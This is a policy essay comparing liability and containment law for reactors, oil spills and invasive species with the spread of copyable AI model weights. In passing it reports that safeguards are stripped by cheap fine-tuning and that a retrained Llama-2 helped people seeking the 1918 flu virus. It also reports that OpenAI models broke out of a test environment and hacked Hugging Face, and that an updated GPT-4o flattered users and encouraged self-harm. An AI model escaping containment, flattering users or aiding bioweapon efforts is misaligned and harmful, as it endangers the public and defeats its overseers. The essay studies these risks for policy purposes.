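# How legal regimes for self-propagating hazards handle copyable model weights

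## What makes a hazard self-propagating, and how model weights get out

A self-propagating hazard produces more of itself after it escapes, so the harm grows without further action by whoever let it out. Invasive species are a familiar example. Newer ones include gene drives, which are genetic elements that pass to more than the usual half of offspring and so can spread through a wild population, and computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without a user's help. Legislatures and treaty bodies regulate such hazards quite differently from nuclear reactors or oil tankers. AI model weights raise a similar difficulty, because anyone who holds them can copy them and nobody can reliably recall the copies. Lawmakers could base rules for weights on any of several existing regimes, which place the burden very differently.

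### What weights are, and what it takes to copy and run them

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers in those calculations that the developer adjusted during training, by running many examples through the model until its outputs improved. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes the weights as what determines the model's output, though the arrangement of the calculations and the training data also affect how well it performs. The weights are stored in one or more files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run or alter the model.

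The size of the file depends on how many weights (or "parameters") the model has and how many bits each one takes up. At four bits each, 120 billion parameters fill about 60 gigabytes. A model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2026 is near the top of the range. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters stored at roughly four bits each, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. The cloud company Hyperstack measured 1.56 terabytes when it downloaded the whole set, which fits on a single consumer hard drive. The transfer takes about three and a half hours at a sustained one gigabit per second, or about 21 minutes at ten. Copying leaves the original in place, so a holder may not notice that anyone has taken a copy.

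Running the model is harder. For each token (a word or piece of a word), Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters, but the operator normally has to keep all 2.8 trillion in fast memory because the next token may need different ones. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do this arithmetic, according to the hosting company Northflank (2026). An operator can rent these chips, so money and skill are bigger obstacles than ownership. Other models are small enough to run on a phone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who use one to diagnose cassava disease without a signal.

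A stored copy does nothing until someone runs it, and fewer people can run the largest models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, concludes that well-resourced actors pose most of the misuse risk from the largest open models. The number of copies alone is therefore a poor measure of harm.

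### Leak and release

Weights leave their developer through a leak or a release. In a leak, they leave the holder's control without permission, through theft, carelessness or an insider. In a release, the developer deliberately puts them where others can obtain them. ("Release" has the same meaning for organisms and programs.) An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, and such releases are routine. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French company Mistral put its newest large model on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, in late October 2026. As a middle course, a developer can give weights to vetted researchers on agreed terms. It is a leak if one of them breaks those terms by passing the file on.

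The difference between a release and a leak matters greatly in law. Whoever releases a model chooses to do so, decides when, and could test the model or ask permission first. With a leak, perhaps nobody admits responsibility, and the holder of the weights may be a victim of theft as well as the source of the danger. Once the weights are out, the two cases look much alike. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights, and people were downloading the model more than three million times a month.

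Removing a file from Hugging Face stops new downloads there, but people who already have it can keep sharing it. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7b, which Mistral released over BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer protocol that no single party controls. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot make it closed again.

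People also share altered copies. Further training on a modest amount of new data produces a derivative model for a small fraction of the cost of training from scratch. It can also remove the developer's safeguards, and once one person has done this and shared the result, anyone else can download it. Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models altered specifically to disable safeguards.

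Guarding weights well does not keep an ability scarce for long if other developers publish models that match it. Mozilla estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by a little over four months. If that holds, perfect security at one laboratory would delay free access to a comparable model by only a few months. That delay may still be worth having, but keeping mussels out of a harbour protects it for longer.

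### One-shot hazards, self-propagating hazards and the two legal tools

A one-shot hazard is one whose harm is limited by what was present at one site or event. A tanker that runs aground can lose only the oil on board. The slick may drift a long way and do damage for years, but the amount of oil never grows. The zebra mussel, which reached the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast water, is a self-propagating hazard. A founding population multiplied without further help from ships until mussels encrusted pipes and other submerged structures. Model weights are harder to classify because a file stays one file until a person or a program copies it.

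Liability, one of the law's two main tools for both kinds of hazard, makes someone pay after harm occurs. Under negligence, that person pays only for harm that reasonable care would have avoided, while under strict liability they must pay even if they took every reasonable care. Liability is meant partly to compensate victims and partly to change behaviour beforehand, because a firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It is one way to shift an externality, a cost that falls on outsiders without compensation, back to whoever created it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, finds that AI developers currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks they create, and lists liability and insurance among the possible remedies.

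Containment rules aim to prevent an escape or stop its spread. They include permits, bans on possession, duties to report, and powers to destroy. They usually do not depend on fault, so an official who finds a quarantined pest in an orchard can act against the trees even if the farmer did nothing wrong. Most regimes combine containment with liability, but in very different proportions, largely because some damage is easier to total than other damage. A court can add up the damage from a spill, and an insurer can price it in advance. If a hazard is still multiplying when a claim arrives, the total damage is not yet known, and a judgment for damages does not remove the hazard.

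### A worked example

Suppose that one copy of something escapes and that the number of copies doubles every week. After *t* weeks there are 2^*t* copies, so ten weeks turn one into 1,024. Now let the authorities remove a fraction *f* of them in one sweep. The survivors, a share 1 − *f*, go on doubling, and they regain the old number after

log₂(1 / (1 − *f*)) doublings.

If one copy becomes two and the number keeps doubling every week, there are 1,024 copies after ten weeks. Removing half of them delays the spread by one week. Removing 90% leaves about 102 copies and delays it by 3.3 weeks. Removing 1,023 copies, or 99.9%, delays it by ten weeks, because the one remaining copy puts the spread back where it began. Only eradication, which means removing every copy, ends the spread. Repeated sweeps can also work, but each weekly sweep must remove more than half of the copies present, or the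 number does not fall.

If each tonne of a 1,000-tonne oil spill does equal damage, recovering 900 tonnes removes 90% of the remaining harm. A 90% sweep of the doubling copies achieves less only because their growth eventually stops, when the lake is full or when everyone who wants the file has it. If they could double for ever, the sweep would leave every later count 90% lower than it would have been, much as with the oil. If growth instead stops at about a million copies, which unchecked spread reaches in week 20, a 90% sweep in week 10 delays that point until week 23. If harm is measured as copies multiplied by the weeks they exist, the sweep prevents only about a tenth of the harm between week 10 and the end of the first year, and a still smaller share over a longer period.

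The example also assumes a constant doubling time, a sweep that hits copies at random, no further supply from the original source, and equal harm from every copy. Each assumption can be wrong for weights. Interest in a model may fade when a better one appears, which slows the doubling. A sweep that removes the few most-used download sites may slow the spread more than one that removes the same share of copies at random. The original source of a published model is usually still supplying copies. The weekly doubling is an illustration, not a measurement of how weights spread.

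### Why economists set invasions apart from ordinary pollution

An invasive species keeps multiplying after the last introduction, so the eventual damage may have little to do with how much anyone imported. *Preventing Biological Invasions* (Baroni, 2013), a master's thesis that surveys the economics literature on invasive species, contrasts this with pollution. Some pollution, such as noise, does harm only while it is being emitted. Other pollutants build up, but the stock normally decays once emissions stop. Many economists have nonetheless treated invasive species as a kind of pollution, a by-product of trade that a tax or a liability rule could reduce to a tolerable level.

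The source is also hard to trace. A regulator cannot see how many organisms each ship discharges with its ballast water, and cannot tell years later which ship introduced a species. Baroni concludes that strict liability is unsuitable, at least for unintentional introductions. The tracing problem applies only partly to weights. The developer of a published model is known, but it is hard to establish who leaked a closed model, or who altered and used a particular copy, since the developer of an open model cannot see what people do with it.

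Decades or even centuries can pass between a species' arrival and its spread, and by then the firms that a regulator could charge may not be the ones that caused the damage. An old rule of thumb holds that a tenth of introduced species establish themselves, a tenth of those spread, and a tenth of those do harm, or one in a thousand overall. Later studies have questioned these figures, and nobody has a dependable way to predict which species will do harm. Misuse of model weights need not take decades to appear, but regulators face the same timing problem. NTIA found in 2024 that the evidence did not settle whether restrictions on open weights were warranted, and warned that such evidence might arrive only after developers had built or released the dangerous models.

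The usual remedy for pollution, a charge equal to the harm that one more unit does, can fail for self-propagating hazards. Simpson (2008), in *Preventing Biological Invasions*, a working paper for the US Environmental Protection Agency, supposes that each shipment has a small probability π of starting an invasion, so the chance that *S* shipments start one is 1 − (1 − π)^*S*. With π at 1%, a hundred shipments bring the chance to 63% and five hundred to more than 99%, after which another shipment adds almost nothing to the risk. Simpson also assumes that once the first invaders are established, later ones do little extra damage. He infers that the best policy is either to do next to nothing, when the potential damage is modest, or to take stringent measures, when it exceeds the gains from trade. Other economists assume that repeated introductions go on adding harm, and Simpson grants that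 his own assumption is unlikely to hold strictly in every case. It seems a fair approximation for weights, though, because a second leak of a model already on thousands of disks changes little. The count of leaks starts again with each new and more capable model.

Perrings (2001), in *The economics of biological invasions*, writes that the risk of an invasion may be very low but its cost high, so markets tend to ignore it. He also writes that control is only as good as the weakest participant. This matters for anything that crosses borders, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of released weights as spreading internationally and irreversibly.

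### The legal features and the four views

Seven features recur in the regimes for hazards of both kinds, and each could in principle apply to weights.

| Feature | What it does |
|---|---|
| Permission before release | Forbids release until an authority has approved it |
| Possession ban | Makes it unlawful to hold the hazard at all, whatever the holder intends |
| Reporting duty | Obliges the holder, and sometimes the finder, to tell the authorities of an escape |
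| Powers to enter and destroy | Let officials go onto property and remove the hazard without the owner's consent |
| Strict liability | Makes a party pay for harm even when it took every reasonable care |
| Pooled fund | Pays victims out of contributions from a whole industry |
| Cross-border consent | Requires a state's agreement before the hazard enters its territory |

People who compare weights to reactors and oil tankers would hold the developer or keeper strictly liable and require it to carry insurance. Those who compare weights to invasive species would give priority to preventing the first release and, if that fails, to finding and destroying copies while they are still few. Those who compare them to gene drives would allow release in stages, each after testing and with the consent of the communities or countries it could reach. Those who compare them to computer worms would have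 the law leave publication largely alone, punish people who misuse weights, and focus on protecting the likely targets.

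## The case for strict liability and compulsory insurance, as for reactors and oil tankers

Supporters of this approach argue that a developer whose weights escape should pay for the resulting harm, however careful it was, and should carry insurance so that victims can be paid. They note that the developer chooses whether to build and publish a dangerous model and keeps the profit, while strangers bear most of the risk. They see little need for a new legal principle, because English judges made a mill owner pay for the escape of water from his reservoir in 1868, and legislatures have since written more detailed rules for reactors and oil tankers.

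### *Rylands v Fletcher* and its narrowing

John Rylands, who owned a cotton mill in Lancashire, hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir. They found disused mine shafts in its bed and did not seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, the water broke through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine nearby. Rylands had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held him liable. The judgment, which Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)* reprints, adopts Mr Justice Blackburn's rule from the court below. Anyone who, for his own purposes, brings onto his land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" bears the risk of failing to contain it. Lord Cairns confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land. An owner could still avoid liability by showing that the victim was at fault or, perhaps,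 that an act of God caused the escape.

The judges had in mind recent disasters such as the 1864 collapse of the Dale Dyke dam, which killed 238 people (UK Human Rights Blog, *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs*, 2026). American courts were less receptive at first. In 1873, New York's highest court refused to apply the rule to a boiler that exploded and flew through a neighbour's buildings. A New Hampshire judge objected that the rule would obstruct progress, since almost anything a person brings onto land can escape and do damage.

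The House of Lords narrowed the English rule in *Cambridge Water Company v. Eastern Counties Leather Plc* (1993). Until 1976, a tannery near Cambridge spilled small amounts of a degreasing solvent on its floor, and at least 3,200 litres seeped into the chalk below. Groundwater carried the solvent to a water company's borehole 1.3 miles away. After a chemist testing his own tap water found it in 1983, the company spent about £1 million on a replacement supply. The Lords rejected the company's claim because nobody at the tannery could have foreseen this kind of damage. Taking care is still no defence under *Rylands*, but the owner is now liable only for types of harm that were foreseeable.

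The solvent was still leaking when the case reached the Lords, and by then everyone knew that it could spoil drinking water. Lord Goff nevertheless refused to impose strict liability for the later leakage, because the solvent was "irretrievably lost" underground, beyond the tannery's control. By the same reasoning, a developer that published a model's weights in good faith would probably not become strictly liable when somebody later found a dangerous use for the model. People often discover what a model can do only after its release, so this could exclude many of the cases that most worry supporters of strict liability. Lord Goff also thought Parliament was better placed than judges to impose strict liability on high-risk operations, because a statute can name the activities and set precise limits.

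In *Transco Plc v Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003), the House of Lords kept the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* but refused to apply it to a burst water pipe in a block of flats. Lord Bingham remarked that few if any claimants had won on *Rylands* alone in the previous 60 years. According to Estates Gazette, a claimant must now show that the thing would be exceptionally dangerous if it escaped, and cannot use the rule to recover for personal injury. Someone who fell ill in a pandemic that an AI model had helped to cause therefore could not use it to recover for the illness. Australia's High Court had already absorbed the rule into negligence in 1994.

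### The American test for abnormally dangerous activities

American courts eventually accepted strict liability, but they applied it to dangerous activities rather than to things that escape from land. Their main guide is the Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law. The 1938 edition covered "ultra-hazardous" activities, meaning uncommon ones with a risk of serious harm that even the utmost care could not remove. A decision on Justia explains that storing explosives was the standard example.

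The Restatement (Second) of Torts lists six factors for a court to weigh when deciding whether strict liability applies. *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor* (Sykes, 2007) describes how the judge Richard Posner explained them through an 1822 lawsuit over a balloon that landed in a New York vegetable garden. A crowd ran to help and trampled the crops, and the balloonist had to pay for them. The factors clearly favour strict liability for the balloon, but they are more mixed for a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe.

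| Factor | The balloon | Publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | High | Disputed, and different for each model |
| Harm likely to be great | The balloon could have landed on the crowd | Yes, if the model gives real help with something like a pandemic virus |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Nobody yet knew how to fly one safely | Largely true, because others can strip out the safeguards |
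| Not in common usage | Few people flew balloons | Many people use AI, but few organisations publish the most capable models |
| Unsuited to the place | New York was crowded and the land around it was not | Almost meaningless, since copies go everywhere |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | The flight was recreation | Disputed, since open models have many good uses |

Posner thought a court should first ask whether care can remove the risk. If it can, negligence law already gives people a reason to be careful. If it cannot, strict liability gives them a reason to move the activity elsewhere, change it or do less of it.

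Suppose publishing a model would earn its developer $50 million and carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million. If the developer has taken every reasonable precaution, it expects to pay nothing under negligence law, so it publishes. A court could in principle call the release itself negligent, but it would then have to weigh the model's total value against its total risk. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $100 million, so it keeps the weights and sells access through its own servers.

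Strict liability can also prevent a release that is worth its risk. If outsiders would have gained $80 million from free use of the model, the release would have been worth $130 million in all, enough to justify the risk. This is a serious problem for open models in particular, because so much of their benefit goes to people who pay the developer nothing.

Posner explained the six factors in *Indiana Harbor* (1990). A railway tank car had leaked a toxic chemical in a Chicago suburb, and the cleanup cost nearly $1 million. The trial court held the manufacturer that shipped the chemical strictly liable. Posner's court reversed, because somebody's carelessness had caused the leak and a well-maintained car would not have leaked. Judges might treat a theft of weights the same way if ordinary security would have stopped the thief. Publication is closer to the balloon case, since the developer's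 only fully effective precaution is not to publish. Sykes thinks the court reached a sensible result but doubts that the six factors are a good way to choose between strict liability and negligence. He adds that economic theory alone rarely settles which is better.

The third edition of the Restatement has a shorter test. The activity must be uncommon, and it must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk" of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, as quoted in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*. The activity's value is no longer a direct factor, as Simons notes in *Robust Rationales, Slender Doctrines* (2009). That change would help someone suing over a useful model, but the physical harm requirement would not help victims of fraud or data theft.

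### Nuclear liability

Winning a lawsuit does little for a victim if the defendant cannot pay. The US Congress dealt with this problem for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and many other countries follow treaties with a similar structure.

Channelling directs claims from a nuclear accident to the plant's operator. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, quotes a Senate report on the reason. Under ordinary law a supplier or subcontractor might also be liable, and working out whose valve or weld had failed could take years. If the operator is liable for everyone, victims know whom to sue and suppliers do not each need their own insurance. Liability is also strict in effect after a serious accident, because once the regulator declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator gives up its usual defences and victims have to prove only that the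 accident harmed them and how much they lost.

Operators must also have funds available to pay for damage. Owners buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance*. If the damage exceeds that, every reactor operator in the country contributes. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the contribution at up to $158.0 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15.0 billion in total, which comes to $15.5 billion with the site's own insurance. A 5% surcharge could raise each contribution to $165.9 million and the combined total to about $16.3 billion.

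This total is also a cap. If an accident costs more, Congress decides whether to provide more money for the victims. Companies had told lawmakers in 1956 that they would abandon nuclear power unless Congress limited their liability. Henson records that legislators chose the original figure more or less arbitrarily, and that one senator wanted a sum that would not frighten the country. A cap weakens the incentive to be cautious. In the example of the model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, a cap of $15.5 billion cuts the expected payment from $100 million to $15.5 million, so the developer publishes the model after all. Removing the cap would not entirely solve this, because a company with $5 billion in assets cannot pay more than that.

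The largest US nuclear claim came from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and claims and legal costs eventually came to $71 million, well within the insurance for a single site. Japan took the same approach, but the Fukushima accident showed that damage from even a bounded hazard at a known site can far exceed the insurance. Japanese law made the operator strictly liable without a cap but required only ¥120 billion of cover. Compensation has passed ¥10 trillion, more than eighty times that amount, and the operator has needed government financing to pay it.

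Nuclear liability law also limits how long victims have to sue. In the United States, victims of a declared occurrence have three years from when they learn, or should have learned, of the injury and its cause. The Vienna Convention of 1963, one of the two main nuclear liability treaties, allowed ten years from the accident. A 1997 protocol extended this to thirty years for death and injury, since cancers can take decades to appear. Under the 1963 treaty, an operator whose nuclear material is stolen remains liable for accidents the material later causes, but for no more than twenty years after the theft. This is probably the closest thing in nuclear law to a rule for stolen weights, although weights, unlike nuclear material, can be copied.

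### Oil-spill liability and its funds

Governments began to write the oil-spill treaties after the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. The current versions, from 1992, make the ship's registered owner strictly liable for pollution damage and generally bar claims against the crew, the charterer and the salvors. The owner can normally limit its liability to a sum that rises with the size of the ship, from 4.51 million to 89.77 million Special Drawing Rights (International Monetary Fund units of account, each worth somewhat more than a US dollar). Any ship carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer.

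If the damage exceeds the owner's limit, an international fund covers the excess, up to a combined total of 203 million units per spill. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea finance the fund, so oil buyers share the cost with shipowners. After the *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999, the fund at first paid claimants only part of their assessed losses because its managers feared the money would run out. States then created a supplementary fund, which raises the total to 750 million units for countries that join it. Victims must sue within three years of the damage and six years of the accident. The United States stayed outside these treaties and has its own oil-spill law and fund.

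A tanker owner owes nothing if someone else caused the whole spill on purpose, for example by sabotage, but an international fund financed by the industry still compensates the victims. Lawmakers could divide the cost of harm from stolen weights in a similar way. A developer that guarded its weights well but lost them to a foreign intelligence service might owe little, while a fund that all large developers paid into covered the harm.

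### What makes these rules workable

The liability regimes for reactors and oil tankers both depend on a known operator. A reactor has a licence holder and a tanker has a registered owner, so people know who would be liable before an accident happens. The developer of a published model is just as easy to identify, though the source of a leak may be harder to trace.

Treaties can tie a shipowner's liability to the size of the ship because a tanker, like a reactor, can release only what it holds. But the size of a weights file is almost no guide to how much harm people could do with copies of it.

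The date of an accident also determines which insurance policy covers it and how long people have to make claims. Suppose that a developer publishes a model in 2026, a stranger removes its safeguards in 2027 and a criminal uses the altered copy in 2031. The developer may have changed insurers several times by then, and each could argue that another's policy should pay. A law could make the publication date the one that counts, but the 2026 insurer would then have to cover harm caused many years later by models that other people had altered.

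Insurers also need to estimate the loss. Henson gives a typical premium of about $1 million a year for a site with one reactor. Ignoring the insurer's other costs, that premium breaks even if one site in 500 suffers a full $500 million loss each year. Insurers can check this rate against decades of reactor operation and engineering studies of how reactors fail. They have no comparable record for published weights, and some already exclude AI from their policies. A pool would also be harder to build. If ten leading developers each contributed $158 million, as reactor owners do, they would raise about $1.6 billion, a tenth of the nuclear total.

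### The proposals for AI

The proposal to attach liability and insurance to the spread of weights comes from Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. The group, which included the gene drive biologist Kevin Esvelt, recruited 17 people with no training in virology to pose as bioterrorists. The participants asked two versions of Llama-2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, how to obtain the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. Meta's own version almost always refused, while a version that outside developers had retrained for about $200 to ignore its safeguards nearly always tried to help. No participant collected everything needed within the one to three hours they had, though one came very close.

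Training the original model had cost roughly $5 million, so the experiment measures how cheaply others can remove safeguards. It is weaker evidence about the danger itself, because no comparison group worked with a search engine alone and nobody attempted the laboratory work. Gopal and colleagues reply that a model can be dangerous without revealing anything secret, because making a plan easier to follow also changes what people attempt. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so this concern is more pressing now than the original results could show.

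They expected the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, to place liability for a pandemic on the unknown person who had removed the model's safeguards, not on the company that had trained it. They proposed instead to make the developer liable for any catastrophe above a set number of deaths or amount of economic damage, whoever caused it. The rule would apply whether the developer published the weights, lost them by accident, or failed to stop an insider or an outside attacker. This goes further than the second Restatement, which takes no position on harm that a third party causes deliberately, according to vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016).

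The scheme relies heavily on insurance. Developers would have to buy it or face severe criminal penalties. Insurers would charge more for models with dangerous abilities, and developers would hire rigorous outside evaluators to bring the price down, so the government would not have to decide which tests to require. A model that could not feasibly cause a catastrophe would cost nothing extra to insure.

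Gopal and colleagues call this regime a less severe version of nuclear liability because it would not cover smaller harms, but it could also be harsher, since they treat a cap on liability as optional. It is not full strict liability, because developers would pay only for foreseeable catastrophes, on evidence that someone knew of the risk. This is close to the rule in *Cambridge Water*.

Henson starts with a more ordinary harm, caused by a program that US hospitals used to select patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. Black patients had spent less on health care than equally ill white patients, so the program chose too few of them. Selecting by illness instead would have raised their share of the patients chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. Henson finds that three of the six Restatement factors favour strict liability here: the risk was high, the harm was serious, and reasonable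 care could not eliminate the risk. For AI, she would drop the factors on common usage and place, and add one for harm that cannot be foreseen even with reasonable care. Under her proposal, companies would need a licence and basic insurance, and would contribute to a capped pool like the one for reactors.

Henson's example does not support her argument very well. Researchers and the manufacturer cut the bias by 84% by changing what the program predicted, which suggests that care could have prevented most of the harm. Her new factor favors strict liability most where nobody could have foreseen the harm, whereas Gopal and colleagues would require a known danger. Her approach compensates more victims, but theirs is more likely to change a developer's decision about a particular model, because developers cannot plan for a danger that nobody has foreseen.

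Porcaro wrote *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Developers say that their models are getting better at hacking and that safeguards will always be imperfect. Porcaro concludes that, as with dynamite, some risk remains however careful developers are. He also argues that strict liability would spare juries from deciding what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months. He suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly liable, so that a victim could recover the full loss from either. This would work better for models on a company's own servers than for escaped weights, because when someone runs a copy on their own chips, the victim has no separate host to sue.

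### The objection that software is not an activity on land

In England, a claim over model weights under *Rylands* would probably fail, because the House of Lords held in 1947 that the harm must come from an escape from land under the defendant's control. Stolen weights leave a building in some sense, but the original file stays where it was. Publication fits the rule even less well, and English judges have disagreed about whether a deliberate release counts as an "escape".

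The barrister's essay on the UK Human Rights Blog nevertheless takes the comparison seriously. An AI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) that can conspire with others is likely to do mischief if it escapes, in Blackburn's sense. A victim may also be unable to prove negligence when nobody can see what went wrong inside the system. But the essay concludes that courts are unlikely to extend strict liability this far, because claims in negligence or for interference with the victim's property would cover most known incidents. Each escape also makes negligence easier to prove, because developers can no longer say they did not expect one.

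The objection is weaker in the United States, where place is only one of the six factors. Henson replies that courts ask whether the defendant's activity is dangerous, whatever the product, and that using an AI tool is an activity. She also points to aircraft operators, whom the second Restatement makes strictly liable for damage on the ground even though flying is common and happens almost everywhere. One reason is that people below cannot protect themselves. But if the dangerous activity is a doctor's use of the tool, the natural defendant is the doctor or the hospital, not the developer. In *Indiana Harbor*, Posner similarly doubted that the company that shipped the chemical was the right one to hold strictly liable for moving it. A claimant suing the developer would do better to argue that publishing the weights was itself the dangerous activity.

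Porcaro sees the kind of harm as the harder problem, because courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for injury and property damage. A pandemic would qualify, and he thinks courts might extend strict liability to hacking, especially where an attack has physical effects.

Product liability does not depend on land, but it has other gaps. Britain's consumer protection statute does not count software as a product. A new EU directive does, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but the victim must still show that the product was defective. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and that exemption could cover some open-weight models.

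Legislation is the more direct answer, and Gopal and colleagues call for it. Reactor and tanker owners are liable under statutes and treaties that name the activity, so courts don't have to decide whether operating a ship counts as a use of land. A legislature could name the release or loss of certain weights in the same way. It would also have to set the threshold, the cap and the period for claims. Lord Goff left such rules to Parliament largely because they require choices of this kind.

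## The case for preventing the first release and responding fast, as for invasive species

Burmese pythons reached Florida through the pet trade. The wild population probably began when somebody released a few snakes near the southern tip of the Everglades before 1985, but nobody reported an established population until 2000. By then a lawsuit could achieve little, because nobody knew who had released the snakes and no pet owner could have paid for the damage. *Python Hunting*, a law review article by Stone and Stone on invasive species and AI, cites research finding that raccoon and opossum numbers in the Everglades have fallen by 99%. Florida pays hunters to kill pythons, yet *Invasive Species*, a 2015 Congressional Research Service report, reported no known case in which anyone had brought an established population under control.

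People who compare model weights to invasive species conclude that the law should focus on preventing the first escape and, if that fails, on responding within days. The Congressional Research Service describes keeping species out as the first and "perhaps only" line of defence, since people can rarely eradicate an established species and may have to pay to control it indefinitely.

Invasive-species law has rules for each stage of an invasion. Import and possession rules determine which organisms people may bring in and keep, and permits let laboratories and zoos hold dangerous ones under strict conditions. If an organism escapes anyway, the law requires people to notify the authorities, who try to destroy the new population while it is small. If they fail, they turn to long-term management, keeping its numbers down and slowing its spread. Costs tend to rise at each stage, and the chance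 of complete success falls.

### Banned lists and permitted lists

The Lacey Act of 1900, the main US federal statute on harmful imported animals, by default lets people import a species that nobody has studied. Only species on the Fish and Wildlife Service's list of injurious species need a permit. The government therefore carries the burden of proof, and has to gather evidence of harm and complete a formal rule before it can stop a shipment. It did not list the Burmese python until 2012. The listing had limited effect, because a federal appeals court held in 2017 that the Act does not forbid shipping listed animals between the 49 continental states.

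New Zealand's Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996 bars anyone from importing, developing, field-testing or releasing a new organism without approval from the Environmental Protection Authority. New organisms include genetically modified organisms and any species that was not present in the country just before 29 July 1998. The burden is on the applicant to supply the evidence, and the authority must refuse a release that is likely to displace native species significantly, seriously damage natural habitats or endanger human health. It can also approve an organism for containment only. The Biosecurity Act 1993 covers border inspection and pests that get in anyway. Graham, in *Snakes on a Plain, or in a Wetland*, regrets that the United States has no centralised law like the Biosecurity Act, and would replace the Lacey Act's "dirty list" of animals barred from import with a "clean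 list" of those allowed.

Because invasions are hard to predict, a banned list lets in harmful species that nobody has yet studied, while a permitted list keeps out some that would have been harmless or useful. The Congressional Research Service points out that very few American food crops and farm animals are native to the places where farmers now raise them, so a strict permitted list in earlier centuries could have done great harm.

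A rough calculation shows when a permitted list does more good than harm. Suppose importers want to bring in 1,000 unstudied species and one of them would become a serious pest, in line with the old rule of thumb. A banned list would admit them all. Suppose also that a screening test catches 90% of pests and wrongly rejects 10% of harmless species. A permitted list that relied on this test would keep out about 100 harmless species and prevent 0.9 invasions on average. It would be worthwhile only if the damage from an invasion were at least 111 times the value of a typical harmless species. That ratio is easy to believe for aquarium fish, but harder to believe for open-weight models that millions of people use, unless the harm is something like a pandemic.

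The case for screening is stronger if dangerous cases are more common. If 50 of the 1,000 species were pests, the same test would reject 95 harmless ones and stop 45 invasions, and the break-even ratio would fall from 111 to about two. For weights, this favours a mixed system. A regulator could let people publish most models freely, as under the Lacey Act, and require advance approval only for the most capable ones, which are more likely to be dangerous.

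Neither kind of list does much to stop organisms that people import accidentally. The Congressional Research Service judges that a permitted list might help against accidental arrivals and that a banned list probably would not. It considers controlling the routes by which they arrive, such as ballast water and wooden pallets, more promising. Theft of weights is a similar problem, because thieves do not seek approval. A list can identify which models a developer should guard, but protecting them requires security rules for the likely routes out, including staff accounts, contractors and backup copies.

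### How the EU's regulation works

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1143/2014* (2014) relies on a list of banned species. Under Article 4, a species can be listed only if scientific evidence shows that it is alien to the EU, can establish itself and spread there, and is likely to do significant harm. A risk assessment must also show that EU-wide action is needed, and listing must be likely to help. Article 5 requires the assessment to describe the species' uses and benefits as well as its dangers. The list now has 114 entries: 49 plants and 65 animals, according to *Further update of the list of invasive alien species* (2025) from Austria's Federal Office for Food Safety.

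This process is slow. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2021) found that a risk assessment took at least two years and the decision at least one more. *Invasive alien species in the Danube Region* (Nuijten, 2026), a presentation by a Commission official, reports that the Commission produces eight draft assessments a year and that 160 species are candidates, 57 of them high risk. Without extra assessments from member states, the Commission would need seven years for the high-risk species alone and 20 for all of them. Traders also switch species faster than the EU can list them. When the EU banned the pond slider, a popular pet turtle, shops replaced it with other alien turtles, which officials then had to assess.

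Commercial value can delay a listing even when the evidence of harm is strong. The American mink does serious damage to native wildlife, but thousands of European farms bred it for fur, and several governments opposed listing it because of the cost of authorising those farms. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1422* (2025) finally added the mink to the list, but delayed the effect until August 2027 so that governments could prepare applications to let farming continue. Developers of profitable models would probably press for similar delays, and a few months could be enough for a model to spread worldwide.

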